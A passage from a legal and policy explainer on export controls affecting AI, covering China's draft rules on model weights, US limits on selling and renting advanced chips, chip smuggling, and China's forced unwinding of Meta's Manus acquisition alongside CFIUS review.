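| Serves foreign users from China by API, website or app | No licence |
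| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | No licence |
| Runs the model in its own data centre abroad | Export, with automatic licensing |
| Gives private weights to a foreign customer or cloud host | Export, with an ordinary licence |
| Assigns ownership of private weights to a foreign company | Export, with an ordinary licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Probably an export, with automatic licensing |
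| Supplies weights that are already public | No licence |

Only the exclusion for devices lets foreign users receive unpublished weights. The ministry has not defined "lightweight", and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies against relying on a product's label. A compressed model for a phone should qualify, but a slightly reduced version installed on a bank's servers in London looks much more like an ordinary export.

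Licensing is less certain for a developer that rents servers abroad than for one that owns them. The ministry offers automatic licensing for computing centres that Chinese companies build and run themselves, for a developer's own overseas cloud, and for similar cases where the risk is fairly controllable. If Moonshot ran a private model on servers rented from Amazon in Frankfurt, it might keep sole control of the weights, but the ministry has not said whether that would be enough for automatic licensing.

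The assurance about APIs and apps is also limited to restricted models, so it does not expressly cover a model trained on core data, whose export the draft would prohibit. Jincheng Tongda & Neal add that a provider may still be exporting technology if it supplies model files or controlled technical documents along with the service.

The ministry's test is whether technology leaves China, so letting a foreign engineer in Beijing work on the weights would apparently not require a licence. American law would treat a similar disclosure of controlled technology as a deemed export. China's Export Control Law has a comparable rule for Chinese companies that supply controlled items to foreigners, but that law applies to military and dual-use items, which are on a separate list.

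### The registration duty

Since 16 October, companies have had to register certain exports of all 40 technologies with the Commerce Ministry in advance. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It covers the three cases described earlier (assignment abroad, licensing abroad and foreign control), and the ministry can add others by notice.

The duty also covers exports that a company had begun but not finished. Suppose Moonshot agreed in September to send a Singapore customer a new private checkpoint of a covered model every month. It would have to register before sending any more.

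The ministry says registration, which is not a licence, is meant to help it learn about demand for these exports and guard against risks. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such a duty, and thinks the government is collecting information for its final decision on what to license. The ministry could still act on what it learns, because the Foreign Trade Law lets it, with the State Council's approval, temporarily restrict or prohibit exports that are not in the catalogue.

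Companies must judge for themselves whether a technology is on the draft list and whether their plans require registration. Akin considers both questions unsettled. A developer that copies weights to its own data centre abroad has not assigned or licensed them to anyone, so none of the three named cases clearly fits. But the registration form includes questions about exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk thinks this may refer to sharing code within a corporate group or releasing it as open source.

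Lawyers have also asked how to treat a perpetual exclusive licence, since it gives a foreign company nearly everything that ownership would. National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that neither the announcement nor the ministry's answers treat a licence as a transfer of ownership because it is exclusive or perpetual. The difference between a licence and a sale is important in biomedicine, where the draft would prohibit selling certain technology platforms but allow licensing them. It matters less for model weights, because a company must already register both kinds of deal and would need an export licence for both under the draft.

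### Would publishing new weights need approval?

The ministry would treat publishing weights more leniently than selling them privately, even though publication makes them available in every country at once. AI technology that is already public through open-source release, academic papers or similar means would be exempt. The ministry promises automatic licensing and similar measures for new open-source releases of AI technology, which would "basically" let exporters proceed as soon as they file.

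It is less clear whether a developer would need a licence to publish a new model with three trillion parameters, but the better reading is that it would have to apply before the first upload. The developer could argue that publication puts the weights in the public domain, so no controlled export takes place. But the exemption applies to technology that is already public, and the weights are still private just before the upload. Automatic licences for open-source releases would also serve little purpose if such releases never needed a licence. Once the weights were published, anyone could pass them on freely.

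The effect of the rule depends on how automatic the licence is. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, reports that exports would proceed "upon registration". If officials must accept every complete application, the rule amounts to a duty to notify the government. If they can ask questions first, they could delay a release for weeks, which would seriously hurt a company racing to publish before a competitor. The National Law Review article stresses that the approval requirement still applies under the equivalent measure for biomedicine. The ministry has not published the full procedure, and a form requiring the recipient and end use is hard to fill in for weights that anyone can download.

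Automatic licensing is also available only for restricted technology, so a developer could not use it to publish a model trained on core data. If such a model leaked, the exemption for public technology might apply to the leaked weights, because it covers all 23 AI entries and the list of ways technology can become public is open-ended. The ministry's answers do not mention leaks, and officials may be unwilling to treat the prohibition as lifted because someone breached it.

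### The ministry's reasons

The ministry says it wants to keep AI secure and under human control. Its main example is AI that writes malicious code, which hostile groups could use against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems. It describes the revision as routine, in line with international practice, and not aimed at any country.

This explains the proposed ban on malicious-code technology better than the licence requirement for large models. Parameter count is weak evidence of whether a model can help with an attack. And if a model's weights are dangerous, publishing them is the transfer most likely to reach people who would misuse them, yet publication would get some of the quickest approvals.

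ChinaTalk identifies a second aim, protecting Chinese intellectual property. In recent years the catalogue has mostly listed technologies in which other countries depend on China, such as rare-earth processing. That aim helps explain why the draft covers private checkpoints and training methods, but not why it makes publication easy, since publication gives the technology away. The most likely reason is commercial. Chinese developers have won users abroad by publishing their weights, and the ministry says it wants to support open-source development.

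The ministry calls the list precise and limited, and says most AI technology will remain free to export. That may change if the two-trillion threshold stays fixed while models grow. The ministry has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated, but has not said when it would revise the threshold.

### Publishing early, or keeping the weights

The exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to publish their largest models before the rule is final, as ChinaTalk points out. A company that does so would not have to apply for approval, and could later supply the same weights to any foreign cloud provider without an export licence. It might still have to register the release now, if publication is one of the cases that require registration.

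This incentive is probably modest. If automatic licensing works as promised, a developer loses little by waiting, whereas publication permanently ends trade secret protection for the weights. An early release makes the most sense for a company that already planned to publish and doubts that approval will be automatic.

According to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Alibaba has withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Those reductions fit the proposed ban on malicious-code technology, but Alibaba's motive is less clear. Keeping the weights in China lets it sell access abroad without an export licence. It also stops competitors from hosting the model and undercutting its price, which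 would be reason enough to withhold the weights without any new rule.

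## Controls on selling chips and renting out their computing power

The American rule that removed the control on model weights in November 2026 also tightened the controls on chips. These controls apply to a chip abroad each time it is resold or moved. Since 19 November they have also restricted who may rent a chip's computing power, so an operator can need a licence for chips that never leave its data centre.

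### Which chips, and where they are going

The two main entries for this hardware on the US control list are 3A090, which covers advanced chips, and 4A090, which covers computers and other equipment that contain them. The thresholds date from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A data-centre chip falls into the highest class if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls into this class if its performance per square millimetre is high enough, which stops manufacturers from avoiding the control by selling several small chips in place of a large one.

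Sending a covered chip to certain countries requires a licence, whoever the buyer is. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the roughly 40 countries already covered, which include China and Russia, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS thinks chips sent to these five are unusually likely to end up with buyers the rules exclude. It decides applications case by case, considering how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American officials.

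The requirement also covers transfers within the five countries, so a Malaysian company needs a licence to sell its used H100s to a buyer in Kuala Lumpur. No licence is needed if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, but the seller must send BIS a monthly report that lists the chips, their TPP, the parties and their parent companies.

The United Arab Emirates gets easier terms. Most transfers there need a licence, but BIS presumes that it will approve them. No licence is needed if the recipient and all end users are on a list of approved organisations.

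### Who owns the buyer

A licence is also required, anywhere in the world, if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. The rest of this section calls Macau and these 22 countries the restricted countries. BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023 to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through foreign subsidiaries.

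The AI Diffusion Rule later moved part of the headquarters requirement elsewhere in the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, companies asked whether the requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS said on 31 May 2026 that it did, even for subsidiaries outside the restricted countries (*Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies abroad received in the intervening year. The guidance did not require their data centres to stop using the chips.

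The table applies these tests to a dealer with 500 H100s to sell.

| Buyer | Is a licence necessary? |
|---|---|
| German company in Frankfurt | No, unless its data centre serves companies from restricted countries on a large scale |
| German subsidiary of a Shanghai company, also in Frankfurt | Yes, because of its parent |
| Malaysian company in Johor | Yes, because of the destination |
| American cloud company in Johor | No, but the dealer must report the sale |
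| Company in Dubai that is not on the approved list | Yes, and BIS presumes approval |
| American company in Texas, buying from a dealer in Ohio | No, because nothing leaves the United States |

The controls can also apply before a chip's first sale. Many designers hire a manufacturer, such as Taiwan's TSMC, to make their chips. Under the November rule, manufacturers and packaging companies need a licence to transfer the most advanced data-centre chips if the designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized". Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized, so those without approval face immediate disruption.

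### Sales to China

Every covered chip needs a licence to go to China. BIS used to presume that it would refuse one, but since January 2026 it has considered applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, qualifies for this review, but the newer B200 doesn't because its TPP is about 36,000.

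The policy limits total shipments of a chip to China to half the volume that goes to American customers, so a company that supplies 600,000 H200s at home could send at most 300,000 to China. An independent laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must have procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. President Trump also tied approval of the H200 to a 25 per cent fee, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026).

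Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia told investors in November it was no longer selling licensed H200s to China. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

### Renting 12 million TPP

For several years, Chinese companies that could not buy H100s could apparently rent them in Malaysia. The November rule restricts this by requiring suppliers to get a licence before supplying covered chips to any data centre outside the United States that they know gives, or will give, companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP.

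It takes 758 H100 chips, at 15,832 TPP each, to exceed the limit of 12 million TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that four of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which each hold 72 newer chips, stay within the limit at about 10.4 million TPP, while five exceed it. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer in most countries receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

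The limit applies to the capacity that restricted companies can use, not to the size of the data centre. A site with 50,000 H100s stays within it if Chinese customers have access to only 700. As the rule is worded, the length of access also makes no difference. A company can rent 700 H100s for a year, or about 6 million chip-hours, without anyone needing a licence, but renting 800 for a single day, or 19,200 chip-hours, exceeds the limit.

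A capacity of 12 million TPP is small compared with what the largest models need. At 16 bits per operation, it equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 2.4 × 10²⁵ in a year. That is slightly more than the largest Chinese training run that ChinaTalk described, but real clusters run well below their theoretical speed. A Chinese developer could use this capacity to fine-tune a model or serve a moderate number of users, but probably could not train a leading model.

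### Two sites in Japan

The rule adds up capacity across "linked" data centres, meaning those whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they work as one. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between linked sites.

Suppose a Japanese cloud company gives a Shanghai developer 400 H100s in Tokyo and another 400 in Osaka. Each site provides about 6.33 million TPP, well within the limit. If the two sites are linked, the total is 12.67 million, so the company needs a licence. It could avoid this by withdrawing 43 chips, leaving 757, the most it can provide without a licence. If the sites share nothing and the developer treats them as separate machines, neither reaches the limit.

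The outcome is less clear if the Osaka chips go to an unrelated company from Beijing. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), it is unsettled whether operators must add up the chips used by separate customers. The rule refers to access for "companies", in the plural, which suggests that they must. The argument against is that two unrelated customers with 400 chips each cannot train a large model together. A cautious operator would count both customers' chips toward the total.

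A Chinese company could also get around the limit by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, for 7,000 in all. Training one model across them would be difficult, because the chips must constantly exchange results over fast connections, and connecting the sites might make them count as linked. But a company that already has a model can run a separate copy at each site and send each user's question to any of them. The rule therefore restricts training more tightly than running a finished model.

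### Chips that are already installed

A chip's owner may need a licence long after the original purchase. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, even if the machine and its operator stay the same. For example, if a Norwegian company lawfully bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 and rented them to European customers, it would need a licence before giving a Shanghai developer access to 900 of them, or 14.2 million TPP, in March 2027. An owner that bought the chips second-hand and had no part in importing them would also need a licence, because the duty falls on whoever holds them.

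The customer's owners can also change. If a Shanghai company buys a Singapore start-up that is renting those 900 chips, the customer's ultimate parent is now in China. BIS would probably treat this as a change to a prohibited use, even though the customer's name and work stay the same.

The rule also covers access through intermediaries. In the preamble, BIS says a licence is needed if an unrestricted customer uses the capacity to train a model for a restricted company or provides models to one. On a literal reading, if a French developer rents thousands of chips in Norway and sells model subscriptions to a Chinese carmaker, its host might need a licence. A preamble explains a regulation but is not binding, so a court might well read the rule more narrowly.

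Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence from BIS by 17 February 2027 if they wish to continue, and applying by then is not enough. BIS has not defined "significant volume", though it seems to mean more than 12 million TPP. Chips in transit on 19 November had 30 days to complete their journey under the old rules.

### What sellers and operators must check

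A chip seller must obtain information about how a data centre customer checks its users, including whether people or companies in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead with the sale. A data centre that has promised its customers confidentiality may therefore have to renegotiate those contracts before it can buy more chips.

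Anyone who sells the chips without a licence must also warn the recipient that BIS authorisation will be needed if the chips later provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that the seller must keep a record of this warning. An operator has to add up capacity across its linked sites and detect when customers get new owners or begin working for someone else.

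The rule still applies when American chips are put in a foreign server. US export controls normally don't cover a foreign-made product with only a small share of controlled American content, but this exemption doesn't apply when the parties know the chips will be put to a prohibited use.

The data-centre rule has one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products, services or content. A Chinese online retailer could rent 5,000 H100s in Oslo to choose which shoes to show its customers, but not to write the product descriptions, because the exception excludes any system that generates text or images. The operator must tell BIS the customer's name, the TPP and what checks it made. The limit on use will be hard to enforce, because the same chips can do both jobs and a cloud company often cannot see which program a customer is running.

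The new rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. A Chinese company can therefore rent a thousand H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under the rule, but renting them in Norway would require one.

### The older control and its 50 per cent test

BIS also reinterpreted its 2023 control on exports "for an entity" based in a restricted country. It now says these words have always covered chips going to a data centre where such a company will remotely use more than half the computing power. There is no minimum size. If a dealer supplies 100 H100s to a Thai data centre for a project in which a Shanghai company will use 60, BIS's reading would require a licence, even though those 60 provide less than a million TPP. BIS has invited companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

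National Law Review mocks the idea that this prohibition had existed unnoticed for three years. Companies had some reason to think no such prohibition existed, because BIS opinions since 2009 had treated renting out computing capacity as outside the regulations. A company facing a penalty for a 2024 sale could argue that it had no fair notice, and American courts are reluctant to punish people for breaking a rule whose meaning they could not have known. The argument would be weaker for a dealer that bought chips on a Chinese company's instructions and with that company's money, since the phrase "for an entity" covers such a purchase much more plainly.

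### Does Commerce have power over a service?

The main legal objection to the November rule is that the 2018 export statute concerns goods, software and technology, whereas renting out a computer is a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls it unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule. It notes that BIS had supported new legislation, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it assumed its existing powers were insufficient.

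Supporters of that bill made the same assumption when the House debated it on 12 January 2026 (*Remote Access Security Act*, 2026, Congressional Record). Its sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, said that under current law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, similarly writes that BIS has no authority to require a licence when Chinese companies train models remotely on American chips. Representative Gabe Amo said only that the law does not "explicitly" cover remote access, and Senator Dave McCormick's office (2025) used the same word when he introduced the Senate version. That wording leaves open whether existing law covers some remote access.

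BIS can reply that it is regulating the chip. It has long required licences for ordinary goods that will serve a prohibited purpose, such as a pump for a missile factory, and the 2018 statute expressly covers in-country transfers. On this view, a data centre that begins working for a Shanghai company has put controlled hardware to a new use, even if the company only rents it by the hour. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

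The bill would also give BIS powers that the November rule does not use. The department could regulate a foreign person's access to any controlled item over a network if the item's use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. That could include a Chinese company's use of chips in Virginia, or of a hosted model such as Fable 5. Congress might sensibly pass such a bill even if BIS already had power over chips abroad, and American judges usually give little weight to unenacted bills when interpreting earlier statutes.

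BIS's argument is therefore fairly strong for new sales and for installed chips that are put to a new use. It is weakest for arrangements that have not changed. If a Malaysian operator has let a Chinese company use the same 1,000 chips since 2025, it exports nothing by continuing, and it is hard to see what has been transferred. WilmerHale notes that BIS has not identified which prohibition the February licences would lift. BIS threatens operators who do not get a licence with "future export restrictions". This threat would work even without a clear violation, because a data centre that cannot buy new Nvidia chips will soon lose customers.

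Few operators are likely to test this in court. Judicial review of export decisions is narrow, as the Legion case showed, and a cloud company that depends on American hardware has little reason to antagonise the agency that licenses its export.

### Bills in Congress

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the Senate has not voted on it.

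Three other bills have a better chance, because leaders of both chambers have agreed to attach them to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reported on 4 December that Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman who needed to approve, had done so the day before. Negotiators have yet to publish the final text, which both chambers must then pass and the president must sign.

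The AI OVERWATCH Act concerns sales to China most directly. In the version that a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Congress could block a licence during that time by joint resolution. The president could veto the resolution, so Congress would normally need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to stop a sale he wanted. Congress reviews large arms sales in a similar way and has never blocked one by joint resolution.

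The final text may be stricter. Kasanmascheff reports that a Senate amendment under discussion in late November would have banned exports of some of the most powerful chips to China outright. The White House has also added provisions on Chinese access through overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Depending on their wording, these provisions might give the November rule a firmer statutory basis.

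The other two are the Chip Security Act, which is aimed at smuggling and would require a way to check where exported chips are, and the Match Act, which would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

### How many chips get through

Nobody has an exact count of smuggled chips, and the available figures measure different things. According to National Law Review, trade statistics show that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips in the mid-2020s. Smuggling could help explain these imports, but so could data centres that openly rented capacity to Chinese customers, which companies then believed was lawful.

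The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because its researchers had to infer the total from indirect evidence, such as press investigations of individual smuggling networks. A month later the Financial Times estimated that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China in the previous three months. It relied on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade, so its figure depends on how many deals it found.

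Prosecutions give firmer but much smaller numbers. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least 160 million dollars' worth of H100s and H200s. According to prosecutors, participants replaced Nvidia's labels on the chips with those of an invented company. At roughly 30,000 dollars each, that sum would buy about 5,300 chips, under 4 per cent of the think tank's median estimate for a single year. The 160 million dollars includes shipments that officials stopped and excludes those by networks they never found.

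The most prominent current allegations concern Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. US officials have been investigating it for export violations and reportedly want to put it on the Entity List. The case became a political issue in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned over a relationship with a woman linked to Megaspeed. US intelligence reportedly suspects her of spying for China, which Beijing denies. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying about what he knew of chips reaching China.

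None of this establishes where Megaspeed's chips went. If the company sent them to China without a licence, it broke a rule that has been clear since 2022. If it kept them in South-East Asia and rented them to Chinese customers, whether it broke the rules before November 2026 depends largely on BIS's disputed reading of "for an entity". The number of chips that evaded the controls therefore depends partly on whether that reading is right.

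Other governments may provide better evidence of evasion. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. Comparing the two could reveal a site that imported thousands of chips but uses too little power to run them. The United States has warned that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter licensing.

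## Selling the company that holds the weights

A company that wants another developer's weights can buy the developer. If it buys the developer's shares, the weights stay on the same servers and still belong to the developer, so nobody has sent, licensed or assigned them. But the new owner chooses the directors, who decide who may copy the weights. If Mistral's shareholders sold the company to an American buyer, the weights of its private models could stay in France while managers in the United States decided how to use them.

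Rules on sending weights abroad do not cover the sale of the company that holds them. Foreign investment review, merger control and the company's own constitution may still block the sale or attach conditions to it.

### Manus leaves China

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks, such as ranking job applicants, with little human help. Its developer builds no models and runs the agent on Western language models, according to Reuters' *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The case therefore concerns code, data and know-how rather than weights, but all of these are easy to copy. It is probably the first publicly reported case of China prohibiting a foreign purchase in its AI sector, according to Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*.

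Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect, founded in 2022, developed the early version of Manus. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* traces the business's later move abroad. A Singapore company with the same name appeared around 2023 and became the app's official developer. Manus launched in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm.

That July it closed its Chinese offices and laid off dozens of employees. It then moved its operations to Singapore without seeking Chinese approval, people familiar with the matter told Reuters. The move helped it avoid American limits on investing in Chinese AI companies and Chinese limits on sending technology abroad.

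On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta, which planned to use Manus's technology in consumer and business products. The companies never disclosed the price, which the press put at 2 to 2.5 billion dollars. The deal closed soon afterwards. On 8 January 2026 the Chinese Commerce Ministry said it would assess the purchase under China's rules on export control, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfers and mergers.

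In March, regulators summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Reuters' sources said the authorities then barred the two from leaving China. The Wall Street Journal described this as guidance rather than a formal ban. The ministry said in April it was not aware of the matter.

On 27 April, the Chinese office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited foreign investment in "the Manus acquisition project" (Xinhua's translation in *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal*, 2026) and ordered the parties to revoke the deal. Meta replied that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law".

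### How China could reach the deal

Meta is American and the company it bought was Singaporean, so China's power over the sale was not obvious. The regulators gave no reasons and named no company. Chambers infers that they probably relied on the Foreign Investment Law, which covers investment in China made "directly or indirectly". The regulators named a project instead of a company's shares, which may mean they treated the Beijing research, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one continuous business.

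Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, also thinks that officials looked beyond where the company was incorporated to where its technology, staff and data had come from. Both accounts are inferences, and a founder can't learn from either how many years abroad, or how few Chinese engineers, would be enough to avoid review. Nobody can test the point in court, because the statute makes security review decisions final.

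The review rules also define control broadly. An investor with less than half of the shares can have control if it can materially influence the company's business decisions, staffing, finances or technology. A foreign investor that owns 20 per cent of a Chinese developer and has a contractual say over who may use the developer's models might therefore need approval.

Zhou believes that the regulators were also worried about technology exports. Chambers is more cautious, because the authorities never found that the export rules applied. At the time, the catalogue's AI entry covered speech and interface technology only if it was designed for Chinese or minority languages. The registration duty that China introduced in October covers foreign control of a much longer list of technologies, so a future buyer would have clearer notice.

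### Undoing the purchase

The security review rules require the parties to a prohibited deal to dispose of the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the deal. Returning the shares was the simplest part, although Meta had already paid investors including Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG. By June the original investors planned to buy Manus back for 2 billion dollars, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026) cites an AFP report that founders and investors bought the company. In October Manus raised more than 500 million dollars, with Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG investing again.

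The two businesses also had to separate their systems. From the start of June, Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data and told its own employees to stop using Manus for internal projects, according to The Straits Times' *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data*. Meta's employees moved their existing projects onto Meta's systems, so Meta kept the work it had done with the product.

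On 11 August Manus announced that it would delete data that certain users had generated since 29 December, the day it announced the sale, citing regulatory requirements "in specific jurisdictions" (The Indian Express, *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds*). Users had until 24 August to download their work and could restore it to Manus from 25 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*). On 1 September Manus said that it was independent, that its founders were still in charge, and that users could restore their backups with no deadline (Global Times, *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*).

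Code and know-how are harder to give back. Meta had already built Manus into some of its tools by the time of the order, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, *China blocks Meta's $2bn purchase of AI group Manus*. Meta can remove the software, but its engineers will remember how it worked. Whether Meta kept copies of the code is not publicly known.

Suppose Manus had owned a private model and Meta had copied the weights to its own servers in January. By April, Meta could have fine-tuned the model and trained a smaller one on its outputs. A regulator could order Meta to return the shares and delete the original weights, the fine-tuned version and the smaller model. Manus would have to rely on Meta's word that it had deleted them, as a licensor does when a licence ends. The smaller model would be especially hard to find because its weights would not match the original's.

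Reversing the sale thus works for ownership but much less well for anything the buyer has copied or learned. The parties can avoid this problem by waiting until the review ends. Chambers advises buyers to make key approvals a condition of closing, and a seller of weights could also keep the file on servers the buyer cannot reach until then.

Meta did not fight the order. Advertisers based in China supplied about a tenth of its revenue in 2024, so it had something to lose, although AsiaOne thought Beijing's leverage would be limited because Meta's apps don't operate in China. Beijing would have found it harder to pressure a buyer with no Chinese customers that was purchasing a company whose founders had all left China.

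### American review of foreign buyers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies led by the Treasury, reviews deals that could give a foreign person control of an American business. It also reviews some minority investments. The president can block a transaction on national security grounds, or order the buyer to sell if the deal has already closed.

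CFIUS handled 347 deals in 2025, of which 166 involved companies with critical technology, according to The National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report*. The president prohibited two deals and ordered the buyers to divest. Filing is usually voluntary, and clearance protects the parties from a later challenge. Of the 140 short filings, called declarations, 51 were mandatory, according to Mondaq's *CFIUS Annual Report To Congress, CY 2025*. CFIUS also looks for deals that nobody filed. It investigated 90, opened 62 inquiries and formally requested a filing in nine.

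Whether a filing is mandatory often depends on export controls. The parties must file at least 30 days before closing if the American company develops a critical technology and the government would require a licence to export it to the buyer. Parties that fail to file risk a fine of up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is higher. Critical technologies include most items that the Commerce Department lists for specific security reasons, but not items that its regulations cover without listing.

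The January 2025 entry for model weights, 4E091, linked export controls to CFIUS review by making the weights it covered a critical technology, at least on paper. A Japanese company that wanted to buy the developer would have had to file with CFIUS. Japan was among the allies whose companies could receive weights under an export exception, but the CFIUS rules ignore most of those exceptions. After BIS stopped enforcing the entry in May 2025, buyers could argue about whether the duty to file still applied.

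The November 2026 rule ended that argument by deleting 4E091, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. The weights no longer require the Japanese buyer to file with CFIUS. It might still have to file if the developer designs its own advanced chips, or if a foreign government owns a large stake in the buyer. CFIUS can still review the purchase, but it is less likely to learn of a small or quiet deal before it closes if the buyer doesn't have to file.

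A letter could restore the filing duty for a single company. The definition of critical technology also includes emerging technologies controlled under the section of the 2018 export statute that Lutnick cited when he restricted Anthropic's models. While that order was in effect, a foreign company agreeing to buy Anthropic might have had to file for that reason alone.

CFIUS reviews investments in businesses, so a foreign company's purchase of only a copy of the weights, without staff or customers, probably falls outside its authority. Since November, such a sale has not usually needed an export licence either. British law is broader because the National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers review the acquisition of a right to use "ideas, information or techniques" that have economic value. They could therefore review a sale or licence of the weights alone if it had a sufficient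 connection with the United Kingdom.

Since January 2025 the Treasury has also prohibited some American investments in Chinese AI companies and required investors to report others. In October 2026 it proposed new rules to implement a later statute, with comments due by 7 December (U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations*, 2026). An American company that tries to buy a Chinese model developer may therefore need to meet American as well as Chinese requirements.

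### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

Some large companies license a developer's models and hire its staff without buying the developer. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders of the American start-up Inflection AI, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its staff. Microsoft reportedly paid about 650 million dollars, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models. Inflection kept its weights and continued as a separate company. Google made similar arrangements with the chatbot company Character.AI in August 2024 and the coding company Windsurf in July 2025.

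This structure suits weights particularly well because, unlike a factory's capacity, they don't have to be divided between the two companies. A non-exclusive licence to a model can come with a complete copy of the file. If the licensee also hires the people who trained the model, it can develop the next version itself, and it loses little by letting the original company keep its own copy.

American merger law gives the parties a reason to choose a non-exclusive licence. Companies must notify the antitrust agencies before large purchases of shares or assets, and the agencies generally treat an exclusive licence as an asset, but not a non-exclusive one. They can still investigate deals that don't require notification.

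Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that hiring Inflection's team and licensing its technology together amounted to a merger it could review, though it cleared the deal. The European Commission also regarded the arrangement as a merger, but it took no decision because the member states that had asked it to investigate withdrew their requests after a court ruling on the Commission's powers.

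Foreign investment review is less certain to apply. A foreign company that licenses an American developer's technology and recruits its engineers may never control the developer. CFIUS could argue that a company that takes nearly all the staff and technology has in substance acquired the business, and under its regulations CFIUS does look beyond the legal form. China's registration requirement covers licences of listed technology but not the hiring of engineers, although the travel restrictions on Manus's founders suggest that officials have other ways to intervene.

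In a licence-and-hire deal, the start-up also keeps its contracts. If one of them is a private licence to another company's model, the hired team needs its own permission to keep using that model. The engineers must also keep the start-up's trade secrets confidential unless the start-up waives that duty, so these deals usually include a waiver.

### OpenAI's charity and its largest partner

A company's constitution can also prevent a buyer from gaining control, even one who can afford every share on offer. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. American charities must use their assets for their stated purposes, and state attorneys general enforce that duty. In February 2025, a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, and the board refused. To accept, the directors would have had to show that the price was fair and that the sale served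 the charity's mission.

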